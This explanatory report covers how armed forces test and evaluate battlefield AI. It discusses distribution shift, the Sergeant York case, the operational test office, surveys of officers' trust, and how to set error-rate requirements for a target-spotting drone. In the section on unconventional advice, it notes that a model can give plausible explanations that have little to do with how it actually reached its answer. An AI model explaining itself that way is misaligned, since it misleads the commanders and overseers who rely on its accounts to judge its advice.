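# How Armed Forces Assess Battlefield AI They Cannot Fully Test

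## Battlefield algorithms and the organisations that test them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in images, steer weapons and aircraft, sort intelligence and draft plans. Before a unit relies on such a system, someone has to judge how well it will work in war, usually through test and evaluation. Testers gather data on how the system behaves under stated conditions, then judge that data against stated criteria. Many newer systems could face too many conditions for testers to cover. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns the department's test teams that "traditional comprehensive testing approaches are no longer feasible" for many AI components.

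Most of the public record on this work comes from the United States. Its Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order, although formally changing the name requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### Four kinds of system

An image recognition model takes in photographs or video and marks what it finds, such as a truck or a missile launcher. The Pentagon's best-known example is Maven, a project that began in 2017. Maven identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The model can miss an object or label it wrongly, and an analyst may not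 catch the error.

Autonomous weapons and aircraft act on what they sense. Israel's Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, circles over an area, searches for air-defence radar signals and dives on a radar it detects. No operator picks the particular radar. Autonomy does not require machine learning, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that run on complex programmed rules as well as those that run on learned models. Testing is difficult because nobody is in continuous control, which moves much of the responsibility for safety from the user to the people who designed, built and tested the machine.

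Decision-support systems offer information, targets or plans to the people who make decisions. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main system of this kind. It shares a name with the image-recognition project but does much more. Vincent describes it as a platform for command and control, following the battle and combining intelligence from many sources. How well such a system works depends partly on what its users do with the output.

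AI agents are models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and memory, with little human direction between steps. A staff officer might ask an agent for a supply plan. The agent would query road and weather databases, run a route planner, compare the results and draft the order. A mistake in the first query could pass unnoticed into the draft. GAO found agents among the uses it examined at the Pentagon, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

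The Pentagon's test guidance covers these systems unevenly. Its guidebook on autonomous systems leaves out decision aids that do not act physically. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of AI, focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as most image recognition does. It excludes generative AI, the technology behind most AI agents, until test procedures for it mature.

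### Why a learned model is hard to inspect

Suppose an engineer writes a rule to treat an aircraft as hostile if it flies faster than a certain speed and does not answer an identification signal. A tester can read the rule and try cases that meet or fail each condition. The Pentagon's guidebook for AI testers calls this sort of AI "just software". It is still not easy to test, because large programs can contain many hidden faults, but when a fault appears, an engineer can usually trace it to particular lines of code.

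In machine learning, by contrast, developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs. The resulting procedure is stored in adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and a large language model billions. The Department of Defense tells its testers that these numbers generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem the model is solving. Testers therefore cannot find a model's rule for identifying a tank by reading its parameters.

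So testers have to learn about the model mostly from its behaviour, which generalises poorly from one test to the next. A small change in the input can change the output, so a correct answer on one image gives only limited assurance about a nearly identical one. Training also involves chance, so the same data can produce different models on different runs. The Department of Defense asks its operational testers to allow for this in their plans. Developers retrain often, and each retrained model is therefore to some degree a new one.

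The problem that matters most in war is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. A vehicle detector trained on summer images of one region may score very well on summer images that its developers held back for testing, then do badly in snow, with a different camera, or against vehicles under unfamiliar netting. Testers could not have predicted these failures from the summer score. They call familiar examples in-distribution and unfamiliar ones out-of-distribution, and the Pentagon's manual requires both in the data that independent testers use. But testers can include only the unfamiliar conditions they think of, and an enemy has good reason to look for others.

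### Two kinds of testing, and one gun

Military testers divide their work into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check whether the system meets its specification. In operational testing, typical users try the system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. Operational testers mainly assess whether the system is effective and suitable. It is effective if a unit equipped with it can carry out its missions against opposition. It is suitable if the unit can keep it working in the field, which includes reliability, maintenance, safety and training.

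A system can do well in developmental testing and badly in operational testing, as the M247 Sergeant York did. The US Army planned to buy 614 Sergeant Yorks for $4.04 billion to protect its forward troops from helicopters and ground-attack aircraft. Each had twin 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis, and a radar and a computer directed the guns. The system used no machine learning. Most of its components were already proven in other weapons, and much of the trouble lay in getting them to work together.

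GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) gives the official history. The Army was in a hurry and allowed about six and a half years from the programme's start in February 1977 to the first unit ready for use. To save time, it overlapped development with production and postponed many tests until production was under way, including cold-climate tests and a full evaluation of whether soldiers could operate and maintain the gun. It also negotiated fixed prices for three yearly batches, but had to order each batch by a set date, regardless of how the gun had performed by then. GAO found that the good prices put pressure on officials to proceed.

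In developmental tests that ended in May 1985, the gun met or exceeded 141 of 163 specifications. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including those in target detection and in surviving certain countermeasures. Operational tests ended a month later, and the Army concluded from them that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it would replace, with some shortcomings still to correct. But the Pentagon's new operational test office judged the gun ineffective at air defence, too often out of order to be suitable for combat, and only marginally better than other weapons already available. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, accepted the office's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. The Army had received 64 guns, and Time magazine put the money already spent at $1.8 billion.

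GAO could not separate the effects of the hurried buying strategy from those of the weapon's technical difficulty, and it credited the strategy with keeping costs under control. The clearer criticism is that the strategy left officials without critical information about the gun's performance in realistic conditions until the fourth year of production. It also failed to save the time they had hoped for. By the end, the Army expected the first unit to be ready about three and a half years late.

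Under the contract, Ford Aerospace, the manufacturer, had to correct the gun at its own expense if it failed the specification. The warranty did not cover failure in operational testing, which includes the effects of weather, terrain and enemy countermeasures. An accuracy score is a technical measure of an AI model, and Wallin (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly warns that such measures may not track how a model or system performs in operations.

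### Why Congress wanted an independent office

The law creating the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) dates from September 1983, almost two years before the tests that ended the Sergeant York gun programme. The dates therefore only partly support the frequent claim that the office exists because of the gun. The programme was already in some disrepute when the law passed. In January 1983 GAO had advised the Pentagon not to use the programme's buying strategy again until it could evaluate the benefits. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the campaign group POGO, lists the gun's test failures as a cause of the law, along with the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam.

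But Congress was concerned about more than one weapon. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), legislators were responding to reports that the organisations buying weapons had a conflict of interest because they also oversaw operational testing, that the testing was inadequate, and that units received new systems that performed poorly. *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, GAO's testimony in support of the bill, also criticised the data sheets the Pentagon sent to Congress for omitting test results and known weaknesses.

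The remedy was a director outside the buying organisations. Under the US Code (2013) the President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. Before a major weapon enters full-rate production, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable. The director cannot forbid the purchase. GAO pointed out that the office can reduce the risk of inadequate testing but cannot ensure that only proven systems go into production.

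According to Time, an early GAO review of six weapon systems found that the office had failed. By 1997 GAO had studied 13 systems and judged the office much more favourably. For one of these, the Javelin anti-tank missile, the office insisted that soldiers carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a design fault, which the Army corrected. Service testers told GAO that the office's extra tests were often unnecessary, or unrealistic given the resources they had. GAO thought the office wanted fewer unknowns before full production, while the services were willing to accept more risk.

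### From developer to commander

A model that finds vehicles in drone video, for example, might go through the full process set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) and the AI test manual.

The developer, usually a company, chooses the training images, runs the first tests and decides when the model is good enough to hand over, even though it has a stake in that decision.

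The programme office is the government team that buys the system. Its head, the programme manager, is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, and has to decide how much time and money to allow for testing and for fixing the problems it finds. The manager must also make sure that testers can obtain the training data and the model's technical details, which is much easier to arrange before the contract is signed. Before units receive the system, the manager must decide which changes to the model or its surroundings will trigger a new evaluation. Government developmental testers work alongside the programme office to find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

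Each military department has a service test agency that reports to the chief of its service, not to the programme manager. The agency decides how to test the vehicle finder with ordinary analysts under realistic conditions, and then whether the results show it to be effective and suitable. For AI, it must set aside test images that the developer has not used in training.

If a programme is on the oversight list of the operational test office (DOT&E), the agency cannot begin testing until DOT&E has approved the test plan as adequate. DOT&E also approves the threats and targets used in the test and does its own analysis of the data. Many programmes are not on the list. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that it shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, the year the Pentagon cut the office's staff.

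The Pentagon's chief AI office supplies policy, tools and guidance on how to test AI, but the instruction gives it no power to pass or fail the vehicle finder. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until 13 November 2026, when it became the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026) after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Existing programmes continue, and the new name does not refer to a new kind of technology. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the name more aspirational than accurate. A more practical concern is that the office's redesigned website names only two of its leaders, and spokespersons would not tell Vincent who was running the Maven Smart System.

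The approving official, whom the Pentagon calls the milestone decision authority, decides whether to field the system, meaning to give it to units for real use. This official reads the test reports but also weighs how badly units need the system, what it costs and how long further testing would take, and may approve it despite a poor report. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review.

The commander still has to decide whether to use the vehicle finder on a particular day against a particular enemy. The ground may look nothing like the test range, the enemy may have started using decoys, and the analysts may have no time to check each detection. The official who approved the system months earlier could not have settled these matters. Operational testers are supposed to help by evaluating whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions in which it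 is expected to perform. What the commander learns from this depends on what the testers measured and how plainly they reported it.

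## What officers want to know before they rely on an algorithm

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had 1.5 million users by August 2026. Using a chatbot to tidy a memo is very different from relying on an algorithm in combat, and troops can ignore a system they doubt. A War on the Rocks commentary opposing the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for deploying new models warns that when nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and then bypass it in the field. Testers therefore have a practical reason to ask what evidence would persuade an officer to rely on a system, and whether a test can supply it.

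### The war college survey

The most detailed answer comes from Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College. In October 2023 he surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, whose graduates include the services' future generals and admirals. Most respondents were aged 36 to 55. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports the full results, and an earlier summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point puts the sample at nearly 100 officers.

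Each officer read nine short scenarios. In every one, the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko varied nine features at random:

- whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- how far people controlled it
- how many civilians died
- how many soldiers it saved
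- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

After each scenario, the officer rated their trust from one to five. The features vary independently in this design, called a conjoint experiment, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected the rating.

Lushenko then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral. These are the average changes when one feature changes:

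| Change in the scenario | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| From 0–2 civilian deaths to the highest number | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| From medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

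Civilian deaths lowered officers' trust by far the most, by about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale. Officers rated a system lower once it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much it helped the mission. Several said they had weighed those deaths against the number of soldiers saved. Full autonomy lowered trust further when the system was used for strikes. For strikes with no human to hold accountable, one officer wrote, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy."

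Officers trusted manually operated systems less than systems that people and machines controlled together, so more human control did not always mean more trust. International and American regulation produced almost identical averages (0.67 and 0.66), which suggests that the officers cared more about having a regulator than about which one. Neither the platform nor which other countries used the technology made a clear difference, although a few officers worried that China might already have found ways to counter it.

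Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but their average scores look more favourable than that. Fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, above neutral. The only reported average below the midpoint was 0.47, for the highest number of civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that it was a big part of the military's future. In an ANU talk, *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026), Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox", in which people often endorse AI-enabled systems they do not much trust, partly because they expect benefits from them.

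The survey has a more basic limitation for test planners. Lushenko told the officers how many civilians had died and how far the technology had helped the mission, which nobody knows before forces use a system in war. Testers can measure precision on a range, but they can only estimate civilian deaths, which depend on where commanders use the weapon, who is nearby and what the enemy does. The information that most influenced officers is therefore among the hardest for a test programme to provide.

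The results also do not generalise far. Lushenko calls the officers a convenience sample that does not represent the US military, or even the Army and Navy. They answered in 2023, without the fatigue and anxiety of a crisis, and some of the random scenarios they were given were odd, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Because the officers never used a machine, the survey cannot show whether they have calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on a system more when it is reliable in the conditions at hand and less when it is not.

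It is also unclear what kind of AI the officers had in mind. The 2026 article presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions, but the earlier summary describes the same survey as being about battlefield technology, which fits the wording of the scenarios better. Lushenko argues that attitudes toward battlefield AI carry over to strategic decisions because senior officers are responsible for connecting tactics to strategy, and he invites researchers who disagree to run a version of the survey about strategic decisions. For now, the findings are stronger evidence about weapons and sensors than about software that advises a general.

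### Cadets, and officers outside the United States

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the war college students did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. A unit could therefore have a commander who wants very few false identifications and lieutenants who will tolerate more.

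Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seem more guarded about AI's accuracy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, surveyed 236 of them in May 2025 and compared their answers with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Each score is the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed. The cadets scored 87.7 on the statement that AI has many beneficial applications, compared with 72.5 for the public. But they scored −6.9 on the statement that AI is more accurate than people, compared with 26.6 for the public, and they worried more about AI's dangers. In an accompanying experiment, the cadets also changed their answers less often than the public did after receiving advice.

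Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but say they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT arrived, and the cadets answered in 2025. Three years of exposure to chatbots might have made anyone more enthusiastic about AI's uses and warier of its mistakes. The cadets also came from a single American institution.

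There is less evidence from other countries, but it points in a similar direction. Lushenko cites work by Miron and colleagues (2025) on senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, who weighed largely the same factors as the Americans. In surveys in 2023 and 2025, students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people remained involved in the decisions. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, lawyers and people leading the adoption of AI. Their concerns included the limits of the technology, legal accountability and the role of private companies, and accuracy figures would settle only some of these.

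### Rely on it, consult it or refuse it

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, would let a machine decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person. "Let the AI do it," he told a round table in July 2026, and added, "But you got to be confident of that." His conditions, according to Military Times (2026), are that the service verifies that the tool does exactly what its designers intended, trains operators to use it that way and gives them plenty of practice. The machine should also start out better than a person at their best, since people get tired and frightened. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Kendall sees simulations and exercises as the key to operators' trust in the Air Force's planned drone wingmen, which will fly alongside crewed fighters.

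Kendall's confidence comes partly from a May 2024 flight in an F-16 flown by an AI system. Defense One (2024) reports that the aircraft and a crewed F-16 chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to launch a missile. The opposing pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and the contest was roughly even. Kendall's other example is a soldier on a rifle range deciding whether to shoot at targets as they pop up. He finds it easy to imagine AI doing that perfectly.

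Both tasks are easy to score. On the range, someone has decided beforehand which targets are hostile, and in the air, one aircraft either gets behind the other or doesn't. Testers can run people and machines through the same trials and compare the results. A decision to strike a building when nobody is sure who is inside is much harder to score, because the testers may not know the right answer either. Kendall's rule is reasonable where a fair comparison exists, but the examples do not show that one exists for the decisions that worry officers most.

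Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, set a similar condition in May 2026. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Bradley can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that people must first be sure it will use violence "only where we intend it to be delivered." Bradley seems to differ from Kendall mainly in emphasis, focusing on whether the machine's violence stays within limits rather than on whether it outperforms a person. A weapon could meet Kendall's condition but not Bradley's, for instance if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers but made them in places where no soldier would have fired.

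Other senior figures want people to make the decisions, with AI advising them. Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official at Bradley's command, said of AI, "it's not to replace operator judgment, it's to enhance it." In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI to help select targets. His units collected far more information than their analysts could process and left a lot of it "on the floor".

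But an adviser can have great influence. According to an analysis from the National Defense University's INSS, operators keep the formal power to decide while the software ranks, frames and narrows the information in front of them, often with little time to reflect. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to strike 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. Several teams can work at once, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target. It does mean that a tester learns little from the label "adviser" until someone has measured how long people have to consider the system's advice and how often they reject it.

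Refusals to let AI make the decision are easiest to find in Lushenko's anonymous survey of officers. One wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." Generals who speak on the record tend to describe a limit that American forces already observe. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that adversaries were developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically, and that the US military was not using AI to replace people.

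A general objection to letting machines decide would cover weapons that armed forces have used for decades. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, notes in the same article that US forces have long used weapons with some autonomy, including land mines, which cannot tell friend from foe. Israel's Harpy also selects which radar to attack. A refusal that testers and lawyers could apply would therefore have to specify the kinds of target, the places and the degree of human control. Suppliers can refuse as well. AP reports that the AI company Anthropic's concerns about fully autonomous armed drones were part of its contract dispute with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who insists that the military be allowed any lawful use of the technology.

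### The machine as a subordinate

Officers already rely on subordinates they cannot watch. In mission command, a commander gives a subordinate an objective and trusts them to reach it without asking permission at each step. Ben Jensen of the Marine Corps University called this "a management of trust" at a symposium on AI and autonomy, according to the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET. He asked whether handing more choices to algorithms might be incompatible with mission command.

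The comparison with a subordinate works well for delegation within limits. A company commander who has lost radio contact can keep fighting because the battalion commander has explained the purpose of the attack and what the company must not do. An autonomous aircraft also needs a task and limits that still apply when the enemy jams its link. Its operating envelope, the stated set of conditions in which it may be used, serves part of the purpose of a commander's intent. Much of this guidance has yet to be written for AI agents. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Air Force leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents.

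Commanders can leave some limits unstated when they give orders to officers who have attended the same schools and exercises, because they share many assumptions. An officer told to hold a bridge does not need to be told that shelling the hospital beside it is out of the question. With a model, designers and users have to state that limit or train the model on enough relevant examples, and then check that the training or instruction worked as intended. A good subordinate will also report that an order no longer makes sense, but a model may continue to follow it unless someone has built and tested a way for it to stop.

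Accountability is another difference. A commander can relieve a careless lieutenant, and a court martial can punish one, but neither can do anything comparable to a model. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that commanders and analysts must answer for a strike even if no human explicitly decided on it. That principle can be hard to apply because, as INSS observes, greater autonomy spreads authority among designers, commanders and operators, which makes it less clear who is responsible. For example, the commander may have followed the approved instructions, and the designer may never have heard of the place where the system failed.

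Officers also want to know how an algorithm fails. Commanders know roughly what mistakes tired or inexperienced people make, and can supervise them more closely when those mistakes are likely. When a vehicle detector makes errors because its inputs differ from its training data, it may give no warning that a commander would recognise. If every unit uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake on the same day. After the model is retrained, a commander's experience with the old version is only a partial guide to the new one.

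Testing can make up for some of this. A lieutenant arrives with a few years of reports and exercises, while testers can put a model through thousands of trials and record every result. *Trust but Verify*, Perry's paper for the Air Force Fellows programme, proposes scoring language models on character, competence and control. A commander might describe a lieutenant in terms of the first two, but should trust a model's good score less than a lieutenant's good record when conditions change. The people who work with the model need testing too. Robert Brown, who directed the Pentagon's multidomain task force, told the symposium where Jensen spoke: "If you're relying only on the data, you'll fail miserably in degraded mode."

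### Descriptions and plans

How much a commander can learn from a model's past results also depends on the kind of output it produces. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College commentary (Pfaff, 2026), separates output about the present from output about the future. If a model reports a tank at a crossroads, an operator may be unable to confirm it at that moment, but someone can in principle go and look. Testers can collect many such reports, count the errors and retrain the model.

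Officers have much less to count when an algorithm recommends a plan. Suppose an AI system recommends attacking through a northern valley at dawn because the enemy will probably withdraw. The staff can check the width of the road, the fuel and the marching times, but not whether the enemy will withdraw. They also can't tell from the battle whether the advice was good, because the army carries out one plan and never sees what the others would have done. Pfaff notes that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

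Pfaff borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as classifying an enemy vehicle, has a right answer that more data or computing power can help to find, while a mystery, such as predicting what an enemy commander intends, has no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, Pfaff would ask whether people and machine together fit the situation instead of whether the model is reliable on its own. Staffs would judge whether the system presents relevant information clearly, whether its explanations are plausible, and whether feedback from events leads to better decisions. They would repeat this assessment in every decision cycle and watch for drift.

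This sensibly describes how a good staff works, but it is not yet a test because Pfaff sets no threshold for adequate fit. The official who approves a system must also decide before any of those wartime cycles happen, so exercises would have to substitute for them.

Descriptions and plans are also harder to separate in practice. "These vehicles are preparing to attack" sounds like a description but contains a forecast. Some forecasts recur often enough for testers to score, such as where enemy artillery will move in the next hour, but a plan for a whole campaign is carried out only once. It may be more useful to break a plan into factual claims, repeatable forecasts and one-off bets, and to tell the commander which parts evidence supports.

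### Sound advice that looks wrong

The hardest case for a commander is a recommendation that contradicts their training but may be right. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) gives an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march a Union army deep into enemy territory without secure supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, one of Grant's ablest generals, expected a disaster but carried out the orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to produce plans that look as reckless to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman.

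Hill and Blair also argue that the more original a machine's strategy is, the harder people will find it to understand. They give the example of a Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, in which the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. Asking for an explanation may not help, because a model can produce a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Asking can also take time, and Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed their decisions to question the system's logic.

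The examples favour bold advice because both plans worked. A commander facing a strange recommendation does not know whether it resembles Grant's plan or one of the many reckless plans that failed. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and find out which odd moves succeed. A war simulator can run as many games, but its designers had to guess how the enemy behaves. The weight Lushenko's officers put on civilian deaths is another reason for caution, since a plan could be militarily brilliant and still kill more civilians than the commander is willing to accept.

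Hill and Blair also stress that Sherman knew and trusted Grant. To give commanders a substitute for that experience, they propose having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. The idea comes from field artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations of the firing data agree within a tolerance. When the systems agree, the commander gets a better-supported recommendation, and when they disagree, people investigate.

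Cross-checking should catch some errors, particularly faults peculiar to one model. But a campaign plan is closer to what Pfaff calls a mystery than to an artillery calculation, which has a right answer. Systems from different companies may have learned from much of the same material and could make the same mistake. The method is also least helpful for the plans that prompted it, because other systems are unlikely to produce the same unusual idea. Sherman, an independent and expert check on Grant, disagreed with him. Under Hill and Blair's scheme, that disagreement would have sent the plan back for human judgement, and the commander would still have had to decide whether to march.

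## Stating what a system must do and counting the trials that would show it

Testers can count the errors of a machine that reports what its sensors detect, which they can't do for a campaign plan. Suppose an army wants a small unarmed drone that flies over contested ground, recognises armoured vehicles in its own camera video and sends their positions to analysts at a brigade headquarters. If the army's only requirement is that the drone be reliable, no drone could fail, because no test result could contradict that requirement.

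Requirements for autonomous machines are often vague, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems, but trying to make them precise can make them contradictory or incomplete. In the guidebook's example, a robot arm has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers who know little about autonomy might write that the arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool, which conflict because the tool is an object. They might instead list the objects to avoid, but the list would not cover a new object left on the bench.

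A usable requirement has to state how often the drone may be wrong, in what conditions, and why that error rate is acceptable.

### Ninety-five per cent of what?

The officer in Lushenko's survey who wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" mixed two measures that testers keep separate. Accuracy is the share of all the drone's classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Testers also use recall, the share of real targets that the drone finds.

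Suppose the drone passes over 10,000 vehicles in a week, of which 100 are armoured and the rest are cars, lorries and tractors. It classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Accuracy and recall are both 95 per cent, but precision is 95 out of 590, or 16 per cent, so about five alarms in six are false. If an analyst needs a minute to check each alarm, checking the week's alarms takes almost ten hours, most of it spent on lorries.

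The drone's precision is low on the road because few of the vehicles there are armoured. If half of them were, its precision would be 95 per cent. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of tanks and lorries can therefore report a figure that is correct for the test images but far too high for the road.

Overall accuracy is even less useful here. A drone that never raised an alarm would classify 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, making it four percentage points more accurate than the working drone. The Department of Defense's guidebook for AI testers gives a similar example of a model that is almost perfectly accurate but useless, because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

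So the army needs a separate limit on false alarms. If the analysts can handle about ten a week, the drone must wrongly mark no more than about one in 1,000 of the other vehicles. Precision then rises to about 90 per cent. Reaching the officer's 95 per cent would require a stricter limit of about one in 2,000.

Developers can usually reduce false alarms by raising the level of confidence at which the model reports a tank, but it will then miss more tanks. Some standard scores combine precision and recall into one number, with equal weight. The Department of Defense tells testers that equal weighting is wrong for most real missions, and that they need to ask the people who will fight with the system how they value each. A missed tank may destroy a platoon, while a false alarm may waste a minute or, if somebody fires without checking, kill a farmer. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends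 that programme offices keep revising these measures with testers and operators as the mission changes.

The army also has to say what it is counting. A limit of one error in 1,000 vehicles is demanding, but a limit of one error in 1,000 video frames allows a false alarm about every 33 seconds at 30 frames a second.

The requirement is now that, within its operating envelope, the drone must mark at least 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles it passes over and no more than one in 1,000 of the other vehicles.

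### Where the claim applies

The drone's operating envelope might be:

- farmland and villages in one region, from April to October
- daylight, and dusk down to a stated light level
- dry weather or light rain
- heights of 200 to 600 metres, with one model of camera
- twelve listed types of armoured vehicle, parked or moving, with or without standard netting

The drone's stated operating conditions exclude snow, cities and thick smoke. The army should also state what the drone does at the limits of those conditions, for instance that it warns the analyst and stops marking vehicles when the light falls too low.

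A person would fill in much of what such a list omits. For example, an analyst who has seen only clean tanks will probably recognise a muddy one. For the drone, someone has to decide whether the envelope includes mud and then find some muddy tanks.

The army may be tempted to shrink the envelope until the drone passes. A drone that works only over dry fields at noon is easy to test but not much use to a brigade that has to fight in November. A wider envelope is more useful, but each condition the army adds means more work for the testers, because the Department of Defense's manual for operational testers requires evidence, and a rationale, for performance across the whole operational space.

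### A trained person, the old equipment or a fixed limit

The limit of one in 1,000 came from the analysts' workload. The army could instead require a drone to do as well as a trained person, or better than the army's current equipment.

The case for comparing a system with a person is that a person is often the real alternative. If the drone replaces an analyst who watches the video, the army exchanges the analyst's error rate for the drone's. Frank Kendall's condition for letting a machine decide, that it should do better than a person, rests on the same idea.

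The Department of Defense's guidance is divided on whether to use human performance as a benchmark for AI. In its guidebook for AI testers, the department called requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" difficult to establish. "As well as humans" could mean as well as the best person or the average one, on a good day or over a month. People also vary widely in how well they do the tasks that armies are likely to give to AI. Seven months later, in its guidebook on autonomous systems, the department recommended existing standards of human proficiency as benchmarks, but conceded that suitable standards may not exist and that some depend on expert judgement.

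The two positions fit different tasks. A service that already scores its gunners has a benchmark for an automatic gun. It may have none for spotting tanks in drone video in the fifth hour of a night shift, in which case testers have to create one. They could show 20 ordinary analysts the same video as the AI, give them the time they would have in the field, and report the spread of scores as well as the average. This takes a lot of video, because the only vehicles that help show which is better are those that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and there are few of these when both are good.

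If the army is choosing between buying the new drone and keeping what it has, it makes sense to compare the drone with the old equipment. The operational test office made this kind of comparison for the Sergeant York, which it judged only marginally better than weapons already available. But a new drone could easily beat a poor predecessor and still produce more false alarms than the analysts can handle.

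A fixed limit is the easiest of these to test, and it gives the contractor something definite to design for, but officials can pick a number just because it sounds rigorous. The army had a reason for its number, although that reason would no longer hold if the brigade gained more analysts or the roads carried more traffic.

A fixed limit is the best pass mark for this drone, but the army should also test trained analysts on the same video. If the analysts wrongly mark one vehicle in 200, an official should know that before rejecting a drone that wrongly marks one in 500.

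### An assurance case for the drone

Testers still have to connect their results to a claim about the system. An assurance case does this by setting out the claim, the evidence, and the argument that the evidence supports the claim in real use.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe what happens when a claim, the evidence for it, or the argument connecting them is missing. There is no basis for confidence in a claim without evidence, and data collected without a claim satisfies a process but doesn't inform anyone's judgement. They worry most about having a claim and evidence without a sound argument connecting them, because this looks like assurance. They are writing about AI agents, which can change as they work and so make the argument harder to sustain, but the same structure suits any system.

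A short case for the drone might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrongly marks at most one in 1,000 other vehicles | 3,000 such vehicles with no false alarm | Testers sampled the traffic and weather the brigade expects | Most of the footage shows the same few roads |
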